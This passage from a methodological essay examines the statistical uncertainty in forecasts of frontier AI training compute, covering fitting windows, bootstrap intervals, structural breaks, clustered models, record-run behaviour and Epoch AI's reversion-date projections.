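| Notable models, February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x | 3.4x to 1,640x | 490 |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5x | 4x to 6x | 64x to 216x | 3.4 |
| OpenAI's flagship GPT series, five models | 10.9x | 4.0x to 62.6x | 64x to 245,000x | 3,800 |

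The two growth estimates for notable models are close, but projected over three years, the earlier one gives a range that spans a factor of about two and the recent one a factor of nearly five hundred. Epoch AI took the recent estimate as a sign that the trend had held, but this is weak evidence because the estimate's interval also includes growth of 2x and 10x a year.

Most of the difference comes from the length of the window. If r models come out each year for L years, Sₜₜ is about rL³/12, and the slope's standard error is:

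σ × √(12 / (rL³))

Halving the window makes the error in the estimated growth rate 2.8 times as large, because it removes half of the models and leaves the rest closer together in time. For example, Sevilla and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 5.6 months from 98 models dated 2010 to 2022, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2 months. Starting in 2016 kept 79 of those models but widened the interval to 4.9 to 10.0 months.

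A growth rate measured over a single year can be almost useless. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the median training compute of notable models in successive years and finds growth of 48x from 2023 to 2024, then 1.35x from 2024 to 2025. It uses the second figure in its later comparisons because the first reflects the arrival of large language models. But growth over the two years averages 8x a year, and the medians could shift a lot if a different set of models had published compute figures.

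### Choosing how far back to go

A longer window makes the slope more precise but may include years when growth was different. In a line fitted to evenly spaced models, growth near the middle of the window affects the slope most. If growth changed once, and a fraction q of the window came before the change, the old rate gets a weight of 3q² − 2q³. For example, if a quarter of the window came before the change, the old rate gets a weight of only 16%.

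The next table applies this rule to a hypothetical frontier with ten models a year and σ = 0.7 OOM, where growth slowed from 6.9x to 4.2x a year six years ago. The last column combines noise and bias to give the typical error that the slope alone contributes to a five-year forecast.

| Window | Noise in slope, OOM a year | Bias in slope, OOM a year | Five-year error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.27 | 0 | 23x |
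| 4 years | 0.10 | 0 | 3.0x |
| 6 years | 0.05 | 0 | 1.8x |
| 8 years | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.7x |
| 10 years | 0.02 | 0.08 | 2.5x |
| 14 years | 0.01 | 0.13 | 4.5x |

The best window here is slightly longer than the time since the break, because two extra years reduce noise by about as much as they add bias. The fourteen-year window has the narrowest confidence interval but the second-worst forecast, and a forecaster could not tell from the interval that the forecast was poor.

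Real forecasters don't know when growth last changed and can't find out quickly. If a forecaster fitted the new period by itself, with the same scatter and ten models a year, a slowdown from 4.2x to 2.5x would take about three and a half years of new data to reach two standard errors. A forecaster who suspects a recent slowdown may do better to show several windows than to pick one.

The choice of start year sometimes matters little. Sevilla and colleagues saw no clear jump at the start of the deep learning era and chose 2010 by judgement, but starting in 2012 changed the doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. In Epoch AI's breakdown of frontier growth, most results were similar for start years from 2017 to 2019. The exception was speed per chip, which grew 1.6x a year from 2017 but 1.4x from 2018. Over five years, using the higher rate roughly doubles the forecast.

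Missing compute figures add further noise to growth rates fitted to recent windows. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 selected AI systems in August 2026. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight systems had a figure, so a fit to the newest data could describe a different group of developers from a fit to older data.

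### How the bootstrap works

Epoch and Sevilla and colleagues get their intervals mainly from the bootstrap, which doesn't require the scatter to be normal:

1. List the n models, each with its date and training compute.
2. Draw n models at random from the list, putting each one back before the next draw.
3. Fit the curve to this sample and record the growth rate.
4. Repeat the draw and the fit, typically 1,000 times.
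5. Sort the growth rates. The 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90% interval.

The variation between samples is a proxy for how differently history could have gone. Sevilla and colleagues also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for error.

Growth rates estimated from only a few models are very uncertain, as OpenAI's flagship series shows. Epoch AI's later table of models includes GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, presumably the five behind the 10.9x estimate. Fitting a line to them gives growth of 11.8x a year. The regression formula gives a 90% interval of 3.6x to 38x, narrower than Epoch's bootstrap interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. The bootstrap's upper end is high partly because about one sample in a hundred contains only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out less than four months apart. Those samples imply growth of more than 1,000x a year.

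About a third of the samples leave out GPT-1, and without it the growth estimate falls to 6.8x a year. It therefore depends heavily on whether a small research model from 2018 belongs in the same series as GPT-4. Epoch AI calls the trend incredibly noisy, thinks a slowing curve would fit better, and prefers the 5.3x estimate from all of OpenAI's top models. Even that estimate has an interval of 2.5x to 10.2x.

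### When the break date is unknown

If the trend has a kink, its date must also be estimated. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) sets out the usual method, which is to fit the line for every allowed date and keep the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. Epoch chose the date with the lowest BIC, which gives the same result for a given curve.

The next table gives Epoch AI's results for data up to May 2024. The frontier rows exclude the two AlphaGo systems. Epoch's appendix describes the intervals as 90%, but its main text describes the first range of dates as an 80% interval.

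| Data and curve | Break | Interval for break | Later growth | Interval for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, change of slope | January 2018 | October 2016 to August 2019 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Frontier, jump | August 2018 | September 2014 to June 2020 | 4.8x | 3.8x to 6.0x |
| Top ten language models, change of slope | June 2020 | April 2019 to December 2021 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| Notable models, change of slope | December 2018 | November 2013 to October 2023 | 5.6x | 3.9x to 107,000x |

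The data on notable models barely constrain the break date. Some bootstrap samples put the break in the last months of the data, where a few large releases can produce an implausible slope. Epoch requires at least ten models on each side of a break, but this does little to prevent the problem, because its later table lists ten notable models from the first half of November 2023 alone. Requiring a minimum number of months on each side would have been a better safeguard.

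A narrow interval for the break date can also be misleading when it depends on outliers. Adding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two outliers next to the break, shrinks the first range of dates from almost three years to thirteen months, ending in January 2018.

A common shortcut is to choose the best break date, fit the later period, and report the slope's standard error as if the date were known. The break-finding software package *sysbreak* (2026) calculates its standard errors this way. The justification is that, with enough data, the error in the date becomes negligible because it shrinks much faster than the error in the slope.

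Compute forecasters may not have enough data to estimate the size or date of a break reliably. Shimizu (2022), in *Asymptotic properties of Bayesian inference in linear regression with a structural break*, simulated series of 100 observations whose average jumped once. When the jump was a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, nominal 95% intervals for its size contained the true value only 69% of the time. When the jump was as large as the noise's standard deviation, they contained it 96% of the time. Intervals for the break date did worse, containing the true date only 53% of the time for the small jump. *Continuous Record Laplace-based Inference about the Break Date in Structural Change Models* (2018) likewise reports that standard intervals for the break date often fall short of their nominal coverage unless the break is large.

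The frontier slowdown is probably large enough to avoid the worst of this. The change from 6.9x to 4.2x a year adds up to about 1.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) by May 2024, twice the typical scatter. For notable models, the scatter is about 1.8 OOM and the break is doubtful, so the shortcut would be much riskier. Shimizu's test used a jump in the average rather than a change in a trend's slope, so the percentages don't carry over exactly.

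Epoch avoided the shortcut by choosing the break again in every bootstrap sample. Shimizu's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst calculates the distribution of the slope for each possible break date, then averages these distributions, giving each date a weight equal to its probability given the data:

p(slope | data) = Σ p(slope | break date, data) × p(break date | data)

Suppose the break was in 2017, 2018 or 2019, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The three dates imply growth of 0.68, 0.62 and 0.56 OOM a year, each with a standard error of 0.04. The variance of the average slope is 0.04² plus 0.0018, the variance between the three slopes, so its standard error is 0.058. Using only the 2018 slope and its standard error would understate the uncertainty by almost a third. In Shimizu's simulations, averaging over dates made the intervals 17% wider on average than fixing the date, and brought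 their coverage back to about 95%.

### Models that are not independent

The variance formula and the ordinary bootstrap both treat each model as independent evidence. In Epoch AI's table, four of the five largest models of 2022 are PaLM and three Google models built on it (Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM). All four have between 2.5 and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP because they share a pretraining run. Any one model is missing from about 37% of bootstrap samples, but all four are missing from only about 2%. The bootstrap therefore rarely shows what the trend would look like if Google had not trained PaLM.

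Models can also share a developer's budget or a new generation of chips. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for how much such links matter. If the data fall into groups of M models, the true variance of the slope exceeds the usual estimate by a factor of:

1 + (M − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the contributions, (tᵢ − t̄)εᵢ, that models in the same group make to the slope error. Epoch AI fitted a line to 428 notable models up to September 2025 and estimated growth of 4.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x based on the slope's standard error. (The headline figure on the same page is 4.4x.) If those models came in groups of 20 with ρ = 0.1, the variance would be 2.9 times as large and the interval would widen to 4.0x to 5.5x.

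A model's effect on the estimated slope depends on its date as well as its distance from the trend, so some kinds of dependence between models add more error to the slope than others. If a developer's models are always above the trend, its early models lower the slope and its late ones raise it. These effects largely cancel if the developer was active throughout the period, but not if it appeared only recently. A shock that affects a whole year is worse, because all the models from that year push the slope in the same direction.

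The simplest remedy is to resample developers instead of models. Each time the bootstrap draws Google, it takes all of Google's models, and samples that don't draw Google contain none of them. Resampling whole calendar years, or longer blocks, accounts for shocks that developers share. To allow for both these shocks and the correlation among each developer's models, MacKinnon and colleagues describe adding the variance from grouping by developer to the variance from grouping by year, then subtracting the part that both include.

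These methods work poorly when there are few groups or when a few groups are much larger than the rest, and both are true of frontier data. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a wild cluster bootstrap in most cases. It keeps each model's date fixed and randomly flips the signs of the residuals, with all of a developer's residuals either flipped or left unchanged together. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) found in simulations that newer versions of this bootstrap can be much more reliable when groups are few or unequal in size.

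A Bayesian model can instead give each developer and year its own offset from the trend and estimate how much the offsets vary. It can also use a prior that makes growth of 107,000x a year practically impossible. But with only five AI models, the prior strongly influences the result, and a forecaster may leave out the offsets. Shimizu's method, for example, handles an unknown break but assumes independent errors.

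### Auditing the estimate

To isolate this source of error, the forecaster keeps the type of curve and the selection rule fixed, leaves out one developer or one year, refits the curve, and records the new forecast. If the curve has a kink, each refit should also re-estimate the break date.

This example uses the five largest models of each calendar year from 2020 to 2025 in Epoch AI's table, which ends in September 2025. A straight line through these 30 models gives growth of 4.6x a year. The last column shows the line's value in January 2030, so it describes a typical model in the top five, not the record run.

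| Left out | Models removed | Growth a year | January 2030, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4.6x | 1.9 × 10²⁹ |
| 2020 | 5 | 4.3x | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| 2024 | 5 | 4.8x | 2.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 2025 | 5 | 4.5x | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| Google | 11 | 4.7x | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| OpenAI | 6 | 4.7x | 2.0 × 10²⁹ |
| xAI | 3 | 4.3x | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Anthropic | 2 | 4.8x | 2.9 × 10²⁹ |
| Meta | 2 | 4.8x | 2.6 × 10²⁹ |
| LUKE's developers | 1 | 4.3x | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

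Removing Google's eleven models barely changes the forecast, but removing LUKE, a language model from the University of Washington and Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lowers it by a third. LUKE used only 1.8 × 10²² FLOP and made the list because there were few large models in 2020. It makes the trend line steeper because it is far below the line and near the start of the period.

*Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) recommends measuring each group's potential effect on an estimate as well as its actual effect. For the slope of a line, the potential effect is the group's share of Sₜₜ, the sum of squared deviations of the models' dates from their mean. The five models from 2020 account for 42% of Sₜₜ and those from 2025 for 30%. The 2022 models, including the PaLM family, account for about 1%, so dependence among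 them matters little for the slope here. It would matter more in a window that started in 2022.

The refits also give a standard error, known as the cluster jackknife. If b̂₍₋g₎ is the slope without group g, and there are G groups:

variance of the slope = (G − 1)/G × Σ(b̂₍₋g₎ − b̂)²

*Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) cites a proof that a delete-one-group variance estimate is never biased downwards, whatever the correlation within groups. For the 30 models, leaving out one developer at a time gives a standard error of 0.047 OOM a year, against 0.040 from the ordinary formula. The 90% interval for annual growth widens only from 3.9x–5.4x to 3.8x–5.6x. Leaving out one year at a time gives 3.9x–5.5x. These standard errors are rough because there are only eleven developers and six years, and none of them would reflect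 a slowdown that affected every developer after 2025.

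## Scatter of individual models around the trend

A forecaster who knew the trend exactly would still mispredict the training compute of most individual models. For example, two leading models came out in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵. These estimates differ by a factor of 13.5, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, so a trend line, which has only one value for that month, can't match both.

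### How large the scatter is

The best published measure of this scatter is the cross-validated error of Epoch's fits to data up to May 2024, which was 0.53 for the top ten models excluding the AlphaGo systems. Epoch's article doesn't specify the base of its logs. A typical miss of √0.53 ≈ 0.73 is a factor of 5.4 if the logs are base 10, but only 2.1 if they are natural logs.

Epoch AI's published slope intervals indicate that its mean squared errors are almost certainly in squared OOM. For notable models, Epoch had 333 compute estimates, a mean squared error of 3.27 and growth of 4.1x a year. Assuming the models were spread evenly from 2010 to May 2024, an error of that size would give a 90% interval of about 3.8x to 4.5x a year if measured in base-10 logs, or 4.0x to 4.3x if measured in natural logs. Epoch's bootstrap gave 3.7x to 4.6x, which is closer to the base-10 interval. The next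 table converts the errors.

| Models and curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss, OOM | Typical miss, factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten, straight line, without AlphaGo | 0.53 | 0.73 | 5.4x |
| Top ten, straight line, with AlphaGo | 0.74 | 0.86 | 7.2x |
| Top ten, change of slope, without AlphaGo | 0.51 | 0.71 | 5.2x |
| Top ten language models, change of slope | 0.42 | 0.65 | 4.4x |
| All notable models, straight line | 3.27 | 1.81 | 64x |

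Recent frontier models probably scatter less. The standard error of the line through the five largest models of each year from 2020 to 2025 implies a scatter of about 0.4 OOM, or 2.5x. This somewhat understates the scatter, because picking each year's five largest models in hindsight leaves out smaller ones that would have been further below the line. Both figures also include errors in the compute estimates.

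### Few runs and uneven dates

Very few models are large enough to show where the frontier is. Epoch's 2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, 25 of which have a compute figure. The median figure is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 are above 10²⁶. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, so a change of plan at one company can shift the apparent trend for a year.

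The delay between training and release varies from model to model, which adds scatter when models are plotted by release date. If training compute grows by b orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, a model released δ years later than usual appears b × δ OOM below the trend line. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training ran from about May to September 2024, but OpenAI released the model in February 2025. At 5x growth a year, the trend rises by 0.29 OOM in five months, or about a factor of two.

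If every developer waited five months, the trend line would be lower, but only differences in the wait between developers would add scatter. If those differences have a standard deviation of three months, they add scatter with a standard deviation of 0.17 OOM. This accounts for about 6% of the variance of 0.53, so timing explains little of the scatter in the data as a whole.

A delay can still make a forecast about a particular model badly wrong. Many people expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and OpenAI released it in August 2025. At 5x a year, the trend rose 17-fold between those dates. Delays can also come from decisions unrelated to computing. *GPT 6*, a page of notes on OpenAI's model, reproduces a press report from August 2026 that the release of GPT-6 Astra depended on clearing new safeguards and that OpenAI's leaders would not estimate the effect on the launch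 date.

A cancelled model affects the data more than a late one, because it may never get a compute figure. A model can also enter the data before it is finished, as when Epoch's list included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth at 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP while Meta was still training it. A forecaster should decide beforehand whether to count such a model when it is announced, when its training is complete or only when it is released.

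### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest case of a developer choosing to depart from its own trend. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT generation as for the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimated that GPT-5 would have used 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute if the pattern had continued. A commenter on the prediction market *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* got about the same figure by starting from Grok 3's training compute and doubling it every five months.

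In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It gave no exact figure for either model, but its spending analysis estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, that is 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's list gives a lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that figure is based on benchmark scores, and Epoch says it has better evidence about the cluster. Even if GPT-5 had used as much compute as GPT-4.5, the forecast of 10²⁷ FLOP would have been two to eight times too high.

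Epoch's explanation starts with a change in the returns to post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Researchers then found reinforcement learning methods that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch roughly estimates that these methods also let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a developer could replace a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train with an equally good one that cost $20 million and $2 million. Total training cost would fall about ninefold, close to one OOM, without any shortage of chips or money.

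That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, which might have produced a better model still. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time, since post-training at that scale needed more experiments and more suitable data, and experiments on a large model are slow and expensive. Meanwhile Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch is unsure how much that mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and distilled it into a small one.

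Whether this counts as scatter depends on how many developers made the same switch. If only OpenAI had, GPT-5 would be one point below an unchanged trend. But Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, whereas growth of 5x a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. The largest training runs kept growing quickly, but they often didn't produce the best models. So for someone forecasting the compute of the *best* model, the shift looked more like a change in the trend than scatter.

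Epoch expected the shift to be temporary. It cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to total compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Our World in Data currently estimates 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which is above the whole range calculated here for GPT-4.5.

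### Do misses fade or accumulate?

Anyone forecasting training compute after GPT-5 has to decide whether to treat its unexpectedly low compute as a one-off and keep the old trend line, or to treat it as a new starting point.

In a fixed-trend model, such as the straight line log C = a + bt + ε, one year's error has no effect on the next year's. If the line is known exactly, the forecast error has the same standard deviation one year ahead as ten years ahead.

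A random walk with drift takes the second:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the log of compute in year t. Each year it grows by an average of μ, plus a shock nₜ with standard deviation K. After a shock, the series has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line. If a company builds a giant cluster early, it moves the frontier, and the next year's growth starts from that higher level.

Farmer and Lafond worked out how far such forecasts should miss. The forecaster starts from the latest value and adds μ̂, the average of the last m yearly changes, for each of τ years. The error has two parts:

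error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (nₜ₊₁ + … + nₜ₊τ)

The τ future shocks are independent, so their variances add to τK². The estimate μ̂ is an average of m shocks and has variance K²/m, which multiplying by τ turns into τ²K²/m. Together:

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

With five past changes, future shocks and error in the estimated growth rate contribute equally to forecast uncertainty at a horizon of five years. Beyond that, error in the growth rate contributes more.

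Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on their 53 technologies with 6,391 forecasts, each based on only five past yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at almost every horizon. To close the gap, they let part of each shock carry over into the following year. The version that fits best implies a correlation of 0.45 between one year's change and the next. But direct estimates from the individual cost histories pointed to a weaker correlation, and they say they can't establish whether the model is well specified.

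They also found that faster-improving technologies are more erratic. The cost of DNA sequencing, their fastest case, fell by 0.84 a year in natural logs, with shocks of 0.83. Extending their two fitted curves to something that grows 5x a year gives K between 0.31 and 0.54 OOM. With the higher K and 14 past changes, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 0.56 OOM after one year and 1.4 OOM, or a factor of 26 in either direction, after five. Adding the carry-over estimated from the cost data raises the five-year figure to about 1.8 OOM.

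Those numbers are only a guide to how large the problem could be. Training compute grows faster than anything in the sample improved, and it is a quantity companies buy, whereas the sample consists of costs. Farmer and Lafond's early work on production suggested that quantities stray from exponential growth more than costs do. Their series also have one value a year, while several AI developers release models in the same month. Treating each release as a step from the previous one would make no sense, because xAI's next model doesn't start from Anthropic's last one. For compute, the random walk has to describe a yearly series, such as the average of the top ten models or the record.

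### Why the record is different

The record run is a maximum, which makes an average the wrong forecast for it. Suppose a line fitted to top-ten models passes through 10²⁶ FLOP for a certain year, and developers release n such models that year. If their scatter is normal and independent, with standard deviation σ, the chance that the largest stays below x is:

P(largest < x) = [Φ((log x − 26) / σ)]ⁿ

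Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. At x = 10²⁶ it is one half, so the chance that ten models all stay below the line is 1 in 1,024. A forecast that uses the line to predict the record will therefore almost always be too low. The next table gives the average gap between the record and the line on the log scale, converted to a factor.

| Models released in the year | Gap when σ = 0.4 OOM | Gap when σ = 0.7 OOM |
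|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9x | 6.5x |
| 10 | 4.1x | 12x |
| 20 | 5.6x | 20x |

With ten models and a scatter of 0.4 OOM, the year's largest run averages 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 90% of the time it falls between 1.8 × 10²⁶ and 1.1 × 10²⁷. Its gap above the trend matches June 2022, when PaLM's training compute was about four times that of the middle of the top ten. The table also shows that a wrong σ shifts a forecast of the record up or down, but doesn't affect a forecast of the average. Because the record holder is the highest of many uncertain estimates, its compute estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

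The record also can't fall, and it rises in very uneven jumps. The next table gives the largest known run at the end of each year. The estimates are Epoch AI's, except the one for GPT-6 Astra, which is Our World in Data's as of 2 December 2026.

| Year | Record run | FLOP | Change, OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | – |
| 2021 | FLAN | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.81 |
| 2022 | A Google model built on PaLM | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.13 |
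| 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.27 |
| 2024 | Gemini Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 0 |
| 2025 | Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.00 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.27 |

No model set a new training compute record in 2024, but Grok 3 raised the record ninefold in February 2025. A forecast of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the end of 2024 would therefore have been nine times too high at that date but correct less than two months later. Scatter around the trend can explain a year without a new record. With ten models a year and annual growth of 4x, such a year should occur about 4% of the time if the scatter is 0.4 orders of magnitude and 15% of the time if it is 0.7.

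The hardware behind these runs also grows in steps. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024. That record did not change for more than five months, then doubled in February 2025 and rose by another 50% in June.

### Testing the two accounts

The first check is to plot each model's residual against its release date, with the points coloured by developer. Long runs of residuals above or below zero suggest that the fitted curve has the wrong shape or that the trend drifts over time. If the residuals are more spread out in the early years, a single σ for the whole period is too large for forecasts made now. The smaller scatter since 2020 suggests that this is the case.

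A forecaster can distinguish a random walk from scatter around a fixed trend more directly by measuring the autocorrelation of yearly changes, which is the correlation between each change and the next. In a random walk, successive changes are unrelated, so the correlation is near zero. With scatter around a fixed trend, the correlation is about −0.5, because an unusually high year makes the change into it larger and the change out of it smaller.

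For the six changes in the record table, the correlation is −0.89. Large and small changes alternate perfectly, and so do the residuals from a straight line through the seven year-end values. This favours a fixed trend. A plausible mechanism is that chip supply and budgets keep growing during a year without a record, so the next large run can catch up. But six changes are very few, and three large and three small changes in random order would alternate perfectly one time in ten.

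The choice between a fixed trend and a random walk greatly affects the expected forecast error, but there is little evidence to base it on. The seven values scatter around their line by only 0.27 OOM, while the yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.52. Ignoring errors in the growth rate, the typical five-year miss is a factor of 1.9 under a fixed trend and 0.52 × √5 = 1.16 OOM, or a factor of 14, under a random walk. The longer history is also evidence against a fixed trend, because the slowdown around 2018 moved compute steadily away from the earlier trend, and compute never returned to it. A fixed trend therefore seems reasonable for the next two or three years, but much less so for ten.

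Forecasters can check either account by measuring interval coverage, the share of later models that fall inside their prediction intervals. The probability integral transform, which *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* uses for technology costs, is a finer check. For each past forecast, the forecaster calculates the probability that the forecast gave to values below the actual one. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Clustering at both ends means the intervals are too narrow, while clustering at one end means the forecasts are biased.

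This test is also weak when the sample is small. With ten independent outcomes, correct 90% intervals would contain eight or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. Intervals that cover only 80% of outcomes on average would contain all ten about a tenth of the time.

The most useful comparison is between two hindcasts made for each past date. One uses the value on the fitted line, and the other adds the average past change to the latest yearly average of the top ten models. If individual models scatter independently around the trend by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM), that scatter alone makes yearly changes in a ten-model average vary by about 0.31 OOM. Any variation well beyond that is movement in the trend itself.

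Farmer and Lafond accounted for the overlap between neighbouring hindcasts by simulating their whole dataset many times and making the same forecasts from each simulated copy. A compute forecaster can repeat this procedure with a fixed trend and with a random walk, then check which produces errors more like the real ones.

Data are still scarce. Epoch's top-ten fit to May 2024 used between 90 and 100 models, judging by its error and BIC figures, but these give only about 14 yearly averages. If each average has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, the 14 carry about as much information about the mean as five independent ones. Farmer and Lafond had similarly short series, many with fewer than 20 years of data, and considered most of them much too short for the standard statistical tests that distinguish a random walk from a fixed trend. They therefore pooled 53 technologies and assumed that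 all followed the same kind of process. Frontier training compute has only one history, so a forecaster who wants more data has to borrow it from other technologies and assume that compute follows the same kind of process as they do.

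## Setting future values by judgement

When past data aren't enough to determine how growth will continue, a forecaster can set part of the forecast by judgement, such as a value for 2032, a ceiling on spending or the year fast growth ends.

### How a chosen value overrides the trend

Suppose a forecaster starts from C₀, chooses a value J for a date T years away and draws a straight line between them on a log scale. After t years, the forecast is:

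log C(t) = log C₀ + (t/T)(log J − log C₀)

This formula doesn't use the fitted growth rate, b. If C₀ is 10²⁷ FLOP and J is 10²⁹ FLOP for five years later, forecast growth is 2.5x a year, whether past data showed growth of 3x or 5x a year. Extending growth of 5x a year would have given 3.1 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 31 times J.

A forecaster can also start on the fitted trend and move gradually to J, giving the line to J a weight of t/T and the fitted line the rest. If b is wrong by δ OOM a year, it then makes the forecast wrong by:

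δ × t × (1 − t/T)

For δ = 0.1 and T = 5, this error peaks at 0.125 OOM halfway through and falls to zero at the end. Without a target, it would have reached 0.5 OOM. But any error in J carries over in full to the final value. If J is a single number, the forecast also looks most certain at the most distant date.

Ceilings have little effect until the forecast gets near them. In a 2023 model of when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, Epoch AI limited spending on a training run with this formula:

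capped spending = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

Here v is what spending would be without a limit, and l is the ceiling. Doubling v raises capped spending by 90% when v is a tenth of l, but by only 5% when v is three times l, at which point the fitted growth rate has almost no effect on capped spending.

A turning date splits the forecast into r years at a fast rate b₁ and the remaining T − r years at a slower rate b₂:

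log C(T) = log C₀ + b₁r + b₂(T − r)

Moving the date by one year changes the final forecast by b₁ − b₂.

### Epoch's reversion date

In 2022, Epoch AI published a projection of training compute to 2080 that depends heavily on a turning date. Epoch assumed that around a "reversion date", growth would slow from a doubling every six months to the pre-2010 pace of one every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips. It simulated 10,000 paths, each in four steps:

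1. Estimate the fast growth rate from a random resample of the models since 2010.
2. Estimate the slow rate from a resample of older models, then take the geometric mean of that rate and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time.
3. Draw a reversion date from a distribution chosen by judgement.
4. Shift the growth rate gradually from fast to slow.

The second step also involves judgement. Epoch AI thought the older data gave too wide a range for something as well established as Moore's law, so it narrowed the range artificially.

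For the gradual shift, let s be the number of years since 2022 and r the number of years from 2022 to the reversion date. Growth in year s is:

g = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1−w), where w = exp(−s² / 2r²)

Epoch AI says w equals one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives 0.61. More importantly, growth starts to slow long before that date. With a reversion date of 2030, annual growth falls from 4x in 2022 to 3.3x in 2026 and 2.4x in 2030. By 2030, compute is already 5.3 times lower than it would have been with steady 4x growth.

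The distribution of reversion dates combined three scenarios, which Epoch AI weighted by its best guesses.

| Scenario | Weight | Time for computing to get ten times cheaper | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 0.75 | 12 years | Almost none | 8 years, to 2030 |
| Middle | 0.20 | 7 years | 3 | 12 years, to 2034 |
| Bullish | 0.05 | 4 years | 6 | 18 years, to 2040 |

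The median projection for the largest training run was 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030 and 2.6 × 10³² FLOP in 2040. The interval for 2040 covered 5.4 orders of magnitude. After 2050 the published medians rise by 2.5 to 2.8 orders of magnitude a decade, but a 20-month doubling time would give only 1.8, so the simulation doesn't quite match its description.

Epoch AI called these results projections, not predictions. They show where past trends would lead under the chosen dates, and Epoch didn't expect them to be especially accurate.

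### Changing the weights

The next table uses a simpler version of the projection to show how much the weights matter. Compute starts at PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and doubles every six months until the reversion date, then every 20 months. The figures are lower than those from Epoch's simulation, so the comparison between rows is more useful than the absolute values.

| Weights (bearish, middle, bullish) | Average reversion date | Average forecast for 2040, FLOP | Median forecast for 2040, FLOP |
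|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 2031 | 3.7 × 10³¹ | 1.0 × 10³¹ |
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 2033 | 2.8 × 10³² | 5.1 × 10³² |
| One third each | 2035 | 9.7 × 10³² | 5.1 × 10³² |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.75 | 2038 | 3.3 × 10³⁴ | 1.7 × 10³⁵ |

The averages are on the log scale. Giving the scenarios equal weight raises the average forecast by 1.4 OOM, a factor of 26. The median stays at the bearish value while that scenario has more than half the weight, then jumps almost fiftyfold. A forecaster who reports only the median could therefore lower the bearish weight from 0.75 to 0.55 without changing the reported forecast.

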